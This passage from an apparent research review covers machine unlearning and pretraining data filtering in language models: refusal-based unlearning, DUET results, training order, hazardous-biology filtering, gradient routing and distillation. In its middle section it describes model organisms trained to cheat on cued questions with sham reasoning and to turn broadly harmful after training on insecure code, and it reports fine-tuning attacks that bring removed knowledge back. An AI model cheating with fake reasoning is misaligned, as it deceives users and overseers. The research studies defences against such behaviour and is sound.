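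Their own method, ReVa, works on the model's internal activations. RMU pushes the activations on forget text towards a random direction. ReVa takes 20 prompts that the RMU-unlearned model already refuses, extracts from its activations a direction **r** that goes with refusing, and pushes the forget text towards that instead:

$$L_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x) - c\,\mathbf{r}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

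Here M is the activation at layer l for token t, L(x) is the number of tokens in the text, and c sets how far to push. After RMU and ReVa, the model refused 60.9% of questions in the first round and 45.4% in both rounds. When BLUR, another unlearning method, replaced RMU, the figures were 64.3% and 63.0%, so the model refused almost all of the same questions again in the second round. ReVa requires a model that already refuses some questions. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for one of the "I don't know" baselines.

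Multiple choice was a poor test of whether unlearned models admit ignorance. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, but they chose it about as often when it was replaced with "I like the weather in California". The NPO model had mostly been avoiding the first four positions. Once the experimenters shuffled the options, it picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and an irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

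Newer methods refuse more reliably. *REDaCT* (2026), which deals with models that reason at length before answering, reports coherent refusals on every question in three forget sets. A baseline trained towards "I don't know" refused coherently on 74.1%, 12.5% and 42.4% of questions. But consistent refusal isn't evidence that the knowledge has been removed, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study relearning attacks in any depth.

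### DUET, a comparison of pretrained and tuned models

The most direct evidence for late erasure comes from *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), which compares unlearning the same facts from a pretrained model and from a fine-tuned copy of it. The benchmark, called DUET in the preprint and DUAL in the conference abstracts, has about 28,600 questions and answers. The researchers built these from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only those that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer roughly correctly.

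They also gave each fact a popularity score by counting the Wikipedia pages, across languages, for the two things it connects. "What is the capital of Poland?" scores 2,435, while a question about who founded Welch's, an American food company, scores 44. To check the scores, they had a larger model rate how well known the facts were, and the facts selected by the two measures overlapped by about 80%.

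The pretrained model was Llama-3.1-8B as released. The tuned model was a copy trained on all 28,600 facts with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO each ran separately on both models for two epochs. The main test used facts about cities, with the rarest 5% or the most popular 5% as the forget set (482 facts each) and 500 others as the retain set. The metric was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference.

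| Facts to forget | Method | Pretrained: forget | Pretrained: retain | Tuned: forget | Tuned: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None (starting score) | 0.691 | 0.871 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Rare | Gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.717 | 0.350 | 0.931 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.987 |
| Rare | NPO | 0.450 | 0.790 | 0.428 | 0.944 |
| Popular | None (starting score) | 0.766 | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
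| Popular | Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Popular | Gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.220 | 0.760 |
| Popular | NPO | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.364 | 0.849 |

The strangest result was on popular facts, where gradient ascent lowered the tuned model's forget score from 0.935 to 0.206, as intended, but raised the pretrained model's score from 0.766 to 0.918. The other two methods had similar effects. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acts as extra training on familiar facts for the pretrained model. They conclude that supervised tuning on the forget data makes unlearning smoother and more predictable, and preserves 10–50% more of the other knowledge.

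Most of these rows are hard to compare because the two models forgot very different amounts. The closest match is gradient difference on rare facts, which lowered the forget score by 0.227 in the pretrained model and 0.231 in the tuned one. The retain score fell by 0.092 in the pretrained model but by only 0.003 in the tuned one, about a thirtieth as much. The exact ratio means little with a loss that small, but the difference is large. Gradient ascent on rare facts also worked better in the tuned model, which forgot more and lost less.

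### What the extra tuning may explain

The tuned copy had just trained on the facts it was meant to unlearn, in the same question-and-answer form that the unlearning used. Ordinary instruction tuning covers requests of all kinds and would include few of those facts, if any, so these results don't show that it makes unlearning easier. To get the DUET benefit, a developer would have to train the assistant on the hazardous material shortly before erasing it.

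The starting scores also complicate the matched comparison. The extra training had raised the tuned model's score on rare facts from 0.691 to 0.987, a gain of 0.296. Gradient difference then lowered it by 0.231 to 0.756, so the tuned model still did better on the facts it was supposed to forget than the pretrained model had before unlearning. Perhaps the method mostly undid the recent LoRA training and hardly affected what Llama had learned in pretraining. But that can't fully explain the results for gradient ascent and NPO, which brought the tuned model well below 0.691.

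Other work also suggests that how easily a fact can be unlearned depends on where the model learned it. Roger and Deeb had more success unlearning birthdays that a model learned in fine-tuning than facts from pretraining. In their main experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues used only chat models, which had already been through instruction tuning. On Llama-2-7B-chat, gradient difference lowered the overlap with the correct answers on fine-tuned facts from 1.0 to 0.25, with a retain-set score of 0.80. On pretrained facts, the overlap fell from 0.82 to 0.30, with a retain-set score of only 0.62. The datasets differ, and results on their other model were less clear, but they too found ordinary unlearning better suited to fine-tuned knowledge and editing better suited to pretrained knowledge. If that is right, much of the DUET advantage may come from recent training on the facts rather than from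 the model being an assistant. *PULSE* (2025) likewise warns that pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge may differ considerably in how hard they are to unlearn.

Gradient ascent on popular facts also removed knowledge the tuned model was meant to keep, lowering its retain score from 0.990 to 0.733, while the pretrained model's score barely changed. With all three methods, the tuned model retained less knowledge than the pretrained one. The comparison isn't fair, because the pretrained model had forgotten nothing by this measure. Still, the claim of 10–50% better retention doesn't hold in these rows, and where it does hold, part of the gap existed before unlearning.

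The pretrained model's score may have risen because the model learned the answer format, rather than because it relearned anything. A pretrained model may well output "Warsaw" and then continue with another question, and the extra words lower its overlap with a one-word reference. Training that makes it stop sooner would raise the score without adding any knowledge.

An appendix gives this idea some support. Borisiuk and colleagues had another language model, from DeepSeek, judge whether the answers were correct. On popular facts, the pretrained model's judged accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804 after gradient ascent, and by about as much with the other two methods. Its ROUGE-L score rose after gradient ascent, although they describe the judge and ROUGE-L as agreeing closely. The format explanation has gaps, though. It fits gradient difference, which trains on short retain answers, better than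 gradient ascent, which has no good answers to imitate. The judge also rated the answers as less fluent than before.

By the judge's scores, the pretrained model forgot some popular facts, though far fewer than the tuned model, whose accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.261. The scores also support the matched comparison on rare facts. Gradient difference lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by 0.226 on the forget set and 0.092 on the retain set, and the tuned model's by 0.201 and 0.009. But the tuned model still scored 0.572 on the rare facts after unlearning, nearly the same as the pretrained model's score before unlearning (0.584).

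The pattern changes with Gemma-7B. Gradient ascent lowered the pretrained model's score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032, with no sign of the rise seen in Llama, but it also wrecked the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Gradient difference lowered the score to 0.141 and NPO to 0.429. The tuned Gemma hardly forgot the popular facts under those last two methods, scoring 0.965 and 0.961. Borisiuk and colleagues say that Gemma shows the same qualitative patterns as Llama, but on popular facts it looks more like the reverse. They also suggest that differences in architecture or training data might explain why the two models diverge. A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, behaved more like Llama.

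They also found that gradient ascent on popular facts changed the activations of the pretrained Llama model less than those of the tuned one, which fits the small drop in judged accuracy. Another measure, the average rank of the correct answer's token among all possible tokens, is harder to interpret. In the tuned model, the correct answers to rare questions had an average rank of 111 before unlearning, although the model got nearly all of them right. After gradient ascent, the average improved to 50. A few extreme cases may dominate this average, so it adds little to the argument that tuning makes forgetting safer.

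DUET shows that a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy can respond very differently to the same unlearning settings. To test whether instruction tuning itself helps, one would have to tune the copy on unrelated instructions, without the facts to be forgotten.

### The order in which a model learned things

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) raise another difficulty in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, which examines the order of training stages. They found nearly the opposite of what we would expect if training on facts shortly before erasing them made them easy to erase, which is that recently learned material should generally be easy to unlearn.

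They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Qwen families in four stages: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other stages kept their order. They then made the models unlearn the refusals, which were a clear target, though nobody would want to remove them from a real assistant. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last.

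They call this a recency effect. It doesn't necessarily contradict DUET, because Llama already knew the DUET facts before the extra tuning, and the tuned copy learned the forget and retain facts in the same stage. But given these results, we can't safely conclude that recently learned facts are generally easy to erase.

Late erasure might remove material from pretraining faster than behaviour that the final stage of post-training has just added, because the pretraining material is older. But faster unlearning often did more damage. In the same Llama model, the average log-likelihood of the correct TOFU answers shifted by about 2.5 when the refusals had come first and by about 0.7 when they had come last.

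Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that no method of this kind can reach the ideal result from every training history. Suppose two models learn the same data in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by Δ₀, and both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set. After t steps the difference is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top X_U$$

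where X_U holds the k forget examples and η is the step size. Each step multiplies the difference by I + M, which stretches it in every direction that the forget examples span. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially. Retraining without the forget set gives one target, and two models that keep diverging can't both stay close to it.

The proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to methods that add a retain loss. But finished assistants have been through many training stages, in orders that outsiders rarely know. In a small follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model two wordings of each unsafe answer and unlearned one of them. The other wording also faded in two of six training orders. Late erasure may therefore weaken other wordings of an answer in one assistant but not in another that learned the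 same things in a different order.

### Suppressing behaviour that post-training created

The best evidence on late intervention against unwanted behaviour comes from models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, which He, Jiang and colleagues call model organisms. To make their first one, which cheats, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released OpenAI model, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor had chosen (E). The sample answers mentioned the cue, continued with sham reasoning and then gave the wrong answer. After this training, the model's exploit rate was 70.3%. This rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the cue but answers with the planted option when the cue is there.

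They then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 new questions that also carried misleading cues. Supervised tuning on honest reasoning and correct answers lowered the exploit rate to 5.9%. Gradient ascent on the cheating examples, with ordinary training on clean ones, left it at 44.7%. GRPO, which rewarded the right answer and penalised the planted one, lowered it to 6.6%.

The released model had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone trained it to cheat. Perfect unlearning would have undone only the bad training, leaving the rate at about 26%. The developer wants less cheating than that, and positive training on good behaviour can lower the rate further.

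He, Jiang and colleagues based their method, PEARL, on work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If something makes the model skip a safe opening, the rest of its answer may be unsafe. Ordinary GRPO does little to fix this, because a partly corrected model almost always starts well and so rarely gets practice at recovering from a bad start.

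PEARL provides that practice. It first collects cheating answers from the spoiled model. During reinforcement learning, each question appears once on its own and twice with the opening of a cheating answer, cut off at a random point. The model writes four continuations from each start, and the method scores them only against one another, as GRPO does with attempts at the same problem. Scoring each start separately keeps easy questions from outweighing hard ones. The model is trained only on the continuations, so it never learns to write the cheating openings. PEARL lowered the exploit rate to 2.0% and gave the highest accuracy of the suppression methods, with and without cues.

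To see whether the suppression would last, they trained the corrected models again, either on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating or on 2,000 examples of the cheating itself. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After unrelated reasoning training | After training on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
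| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate in all three cases, but only a small share of the cheating that each method had suppressed came back. The recovery fraction was 0.08 for supervised tuning and 0.03 for PEARL. That is encouraging for a late erasure that has to survive a customer's fine-tuning, though 6,000 examples is a short run for post-training.

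The results differed on the smaller Qwen3-4B. PEARL and supervised tuning were both at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but plain supervised tuning held up much better after 2,000. He, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the cue, which gives supervised training a definite target to train against. After unrelated reasoning training, all the methods ended between 4.0% and 5.2%.

Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6%, mainly because the model stopped giving usable answers to the cued questions. It answered only 0.7% of them correctly, so the exploit rate is misleading without the accuracy score.

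Their second model organism, GPT-OSS-20B trained on insecure code, had no specific cue for unlearning to target. After that training, 29.5% of its answers to ordinary open-ended questions were harmful, a spread from a narrow task known as emergent misalignment. Supervised tuning on general safety advice lowered the rate to 3.8%, and PEARL, applied after a short round of supervised tuning, lowered it to 1.0%. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% with supervised tuning but only 1.7% with PEARL. Unrelated reasoning training brought back almost none of the harmful behavior with any of the methods.

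The released model, which had never been trained on the insecure code, served as the necessary control and reached 26.5% after the same 18,000 examples. Fast relearning would have suggested hidden traces of the old behaviour, but the corrected models relearned it more slowly than the released model learned it. This doesn't prove that the old behaviour had left the weights, since training a model to resist bad behaviour could mask whatever remained.

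PEARL's success depends on favourable conditions. The developer already knows what the bad behaviour is, has a judge that can recognise it, and can collect plenty of examples. He, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may work less well on subtle behaviour, and subtle deception is what Roger worried about most. The researchers also installed both behaviours themselves, in short LoRA runs just before trying to suppress them. A tendency that a model learned from millions of documents in pretraining may be harder to suppress, just as pretrained facts seem harder to unlearn than fine-tuned ones.

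## The case for keeping the material out of pretraining

If a developer leaves the unwanted material out of the pretraining text, it has nothing to erase before or after instruction tuning. Later training can still teach the model the material, but it can't bring back knowledge the model never had. Leaving the material out should help most with knowledge from pretraining, which unlearning seems to handle worst. But the developer has to find the material among hundreds of millions of documents before training starts. If the developer later finds that it missed some, it has to pretrain again or use unlearning.

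### Filtering 550 billion tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning work on pathogens that could help make either vaccines or weapons. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the first 500 billion came from the web. The last 50 billion, in a phase they call annealing (also called midtraining), mixed web pages with scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-style data.

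The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. In the second, a small classifier scores the text of documents containing at least two of the terms. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document the first stage flags. It removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a small amount of repeated data so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

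O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix WMDP's biology test, because some questions could be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three language models all picked the right answer to 405 questions when shown only the options. The researchers removed those 405 questions. They also ran a cloze test, which hides the list of options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing also scores 25% on the cloze test.

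| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lost only 42% (strong) and 50% (weak) of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead may come partly from hazardous knowledge that slipped through, and partly from ordinary biology or shortcuts that survived the repair. The unfiltered model also didn't know much; by comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

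Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but the pretraining itself was expensive. The project's runs came under a $476,000 computing contract. Most university groups could not afford that, though it is a trivial sum for a large AI company.

The word list is also crude. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even so, the general scores barely changed. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the models, writes in a companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, that it was surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concludes that filtering too little is the more common worry. That may be right for most users, but broad tests like MMLU contain few of the questions a virologist would ask, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have effects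 that standard benchmarks miss.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps, to test whether they would learn the material that had been kept out of pretraining. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining.

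The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to turn the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Before any tampering, it did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed where they were. Circuit breaking must therefore have left much of the knowledge in place, and knowledge suppressed this way in a base model could return when the model is tuned on ordinary requests.

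The value of resisting 10,000 steps of training depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data will be the bottleneck, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, so an attacker who needs only the papers would spend less.

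Work on biology models adds a caution. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of pretraining, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back.

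Developers may be able to go beyond filtering and make a model harder to teach the filtered material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also interleaved gradient-ascent steps against medical knowledge with the ordinary training. At a billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model with filtering alone to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Since the model with filtering alone had not been trained on the medical text either, the difference shows some added resistance to learning it. The method somewhat worsens prediction of the text the developer wants to keep, though Glarou and Jaggi report that the trade-off improves as models grow.

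Filtering doesn't stop a model from using material that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented the models from doing this, and models with both protections gave the best results across the range of attacks. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

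I would not count the prompt weakness too heavily against filtering, since a person who already has the right paper gains less from a model that can read it. O'Brien and colleagues even see a use for it, because a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted researchers a model connected to a library of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without the library.

### From base models to assistants

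Nearly all of these results concern base models. O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction tuning, although about a fifth of the annealing data consisted of instructions and answered questions. To check whether the filtered models were simply bad at tests, they trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. This was the closest they came to instruction tuning. The weakly filtered model's score on hazardous biology rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, a recovery fraction of 0.20 relative to the unfiltered model's starting score of 43.6%. But the unfiltered model also gained about two points, so both had probably just become better at multiple choice.

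*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides evidence from instruction-tuned models. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents because an otherwise harmless page may contain a few sentences of medicine, and a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

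The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with the blank marker predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

After instruction tuning, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. In versions tuned for chat, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions as ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. At this scale, then, instruction tuning did not restore the medical knowledge left out of pretraining. The tuned models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered one, which counters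 the worry that a model must know a subject to decline to discuss it.

*Deep Ignorance* also tests how filtering affects the tendencies of tuned models, with less favorable results. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from another research group, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered assistant resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it gave in more often when the prompt contained examples of harmful compliance. Other groups have likewise found that training on some bad data can make later correction easier. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which need no special knowledge.

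### What AI companies disclose

Some companies filter pretraining data for safety. OpenAI writes in the model card for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o too, but that the big laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about their data. O'Brien and colleagues found several more developers who mention such filtering, none of whom had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

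Anthropic published an experiment on this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models with and without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They saw no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities. The effect is modest, and the unfiltered model scored not far above guessing to begin with. They left testing whether the effect withstands fine-tuning to future work, and they don't say whether Anthropic trains its released Claude models this way.

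Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on test documents but filter pretraining data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the best of their classifiers on synthetic test documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

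Another objection to data filtering is that it can be used for censorship, and this is harder to answer because the filtering can be secret. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that filtering lets whoever controls the training suppress chosen information. Someone who filters or manipulates public data could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A government could remove information about a massacre from training data with much the same tools that remove virology, and users would have trouble noticing the omission because nothing in the model would indicate it.

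### Confining knowledge to weights that can be removed

Filtering documents loses useful text when the filter is too strict and lets hazardous text through when it is too lax. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids some of this problem by training on all the text and steering the unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the model, which the developer can then delete.

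*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a few attention heads and other internal units in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change. For some of the text labelled as safe, the developer temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. The whole model trains on all other text in the usual way. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

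The method is attractive because it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to confine Spanish to the reserved weights of a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

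They then removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it on biology until it matched an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

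Masking matched the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. It slowed general learning by about 5%, so the developer would need that much extra training. Part of its resistance may come from making the model slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models of equal general ability, its later recovery resembled that of the weaker filter.

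Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. They train a subject's modules only on text about that subject and, occasionally, general text. Switching those modules off removes most of the model's ability in the subject. A company could therefore pretrain one model and turn the virology modules on for a vaccine laboratory but off for the public. Filtering the data instead would take a separate pretraining run for each of the five combinations they tested.

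Roland and colleagues trained one model of 800 million parameters with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Removing a module closely matched training a separate model on filtered data, and the match held in tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When some of the sensitive text had no labels, removing the modules eliminated far more of the ability than filtering did. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, though, and they expect a larger one to bring back some of the ability. The shared weights also learn from the sensitive text in half of its batches, so the separation is incomplete by design.

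With these methods, a developer that deletes the reserved weights before instruction tuning has to tune the restricted and full models separately. If it deletes them afterwards, one round of tuning might serve both, but training on answers about virology could store some of that knowledge in the shared weights. The developer could probably prevent this by using the same routing during post-training, but it would then have to label the tuning data as well.

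### Unlearning a model and training a copy

Filtering and routing have to start in pretraining, so they can't help with an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to add the separation later in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Further training on hazardous text changes only a set of removable experts and the routers, which choose the experts for each token. The original experts train on general text with the removable ones switched off, which should make the original experts' hazardous knowledge fade. The attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen throughout, which protects general ability but would also preserve any hazardous knowledge they hold.

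In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead train a new copy of the model only on the old one's outputs. Training one model (the student) to imitate the predictions of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and companies already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones.

Their first experiment shows why a copy might help. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone to serve as an ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights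 and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Both imitators had the same teacher and ended with almost the same behaviour, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

In practice no ideal teacher exists, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. Its weights still hold the suppressed ability, but the student is trained only on its predictions. If those predictions are close to random on Korean text, the student can learn very little Korean from them. The student does inherit any of the ability that still shows in the predictions. In a similar test on arithmetic, one unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the multiplication and division it should have lost, compared with 1.3% for another method, and the first teacher's students were less resistant to relearning.

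Training a student from scratch costs a lot, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The method, UNDO, has three steps. The developer unlearns the material, damages the weights of a copy, and then trains the copy on the unlearned model's outputs until its general ability returns. The damage follows

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

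where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to give up. With α at 0 nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the copy starts from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning harder but needed more training to repair, and β mattered much less.

In the tests on language and arithmetic, UNDO's strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the unlearning step needs few examples and the distillation needs no labels. Sondej's group had worried that repairing a damaged model would restore the erased knowledge along with everything else. UNDO largely avoids this because the teacher model used for the repair no longer shows that knowledge.

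The results on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, were weaker. Lee, Foote and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter, without adding noise, and distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The model resisted relearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material better than it did after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to the short distillation and expect companies with more data and computing to do better. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could test this with fairly little extra work by unlearning the large model first and then giving the small one its normal post-training.

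## Whether an erasure in the base model survives later training

Erasing knowledge from the base model gains very little if later training often brings it back. In the most direct test, a small experiment, Klochkov unlearned news articles from a base model, and most of the forgotten knowledge came back after instruction tuning on unrelated data.

### Instruction tuning after unlearning

Klochkov used the news task from MUSE, in which Llama-2 7B first trains on two sets of BBC articles and then has to forget one of them. His unlearning method, the mean teacher, keeps a working copy of the model and a reference copy. The working copy trains on the unlearning loss plus a penalty for departing from the reference copy's predictions on ordinary web text. After each step the reference copy moves slightly towards the working copy:

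$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\left[\alpha L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t) + D(\theta_t,\theta'_t)\right], \qquad \theta'_{t+1} = (1-\eta\kappa)\,\theta'_t + \eta\kappa\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here θ is the working copy, θ′ the reference copy, D the penalty, η the step size, α the weight on the unlearning loss, and κ the rate at which the reference copy follows the working copy. Each step stays close to a recent version of the model, so it should do little damage, but many steps together can still move the model far from where it started.

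The unlearning loss was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of an article it should forget. Gradient ascent starts slowly on memorised text because its gradient is close to zero when p is close to 1. The gradient of −log(1 − p) is largest when p is close to 1 and shrinks as p falls.

He then tuned the unlearned model on Magpie-Pro-300K-Filtered, a public set of requests and answers that is unlikely to overlap with the news articles. All scores run from 0 to 100.

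| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After instruction tuning | Model that never saw the forgotten articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
| Questions about kept articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Word-for-word recall of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | not reported |

For the questions about forgotten articles, the recovery fraction is

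$$R = \frac{58.1 - 40.2}{64.2 - 40.2} = \frac{17.9}{24.0} \approx 0.75$$

so about three quarters of the lost performance returned. The last column leads to much the same conclusion. Training on the articles had been worth 31.1 points (64.2 − 33.1). After unlearning, the model was only 7.1 points above the model that never saw them, but after instruction tuning it was 25.0 points above.

Part of that rise may come from the model getting better at answering questions in general. Klochkov doesn't report how the same tuning affects the model that never saw the articles, so this can't be ruled out. The general improvement is probably small, because tuning raised the score on questions of the same form about kept articles by only 2.2 points, though a model that already answers well has less room to improve.

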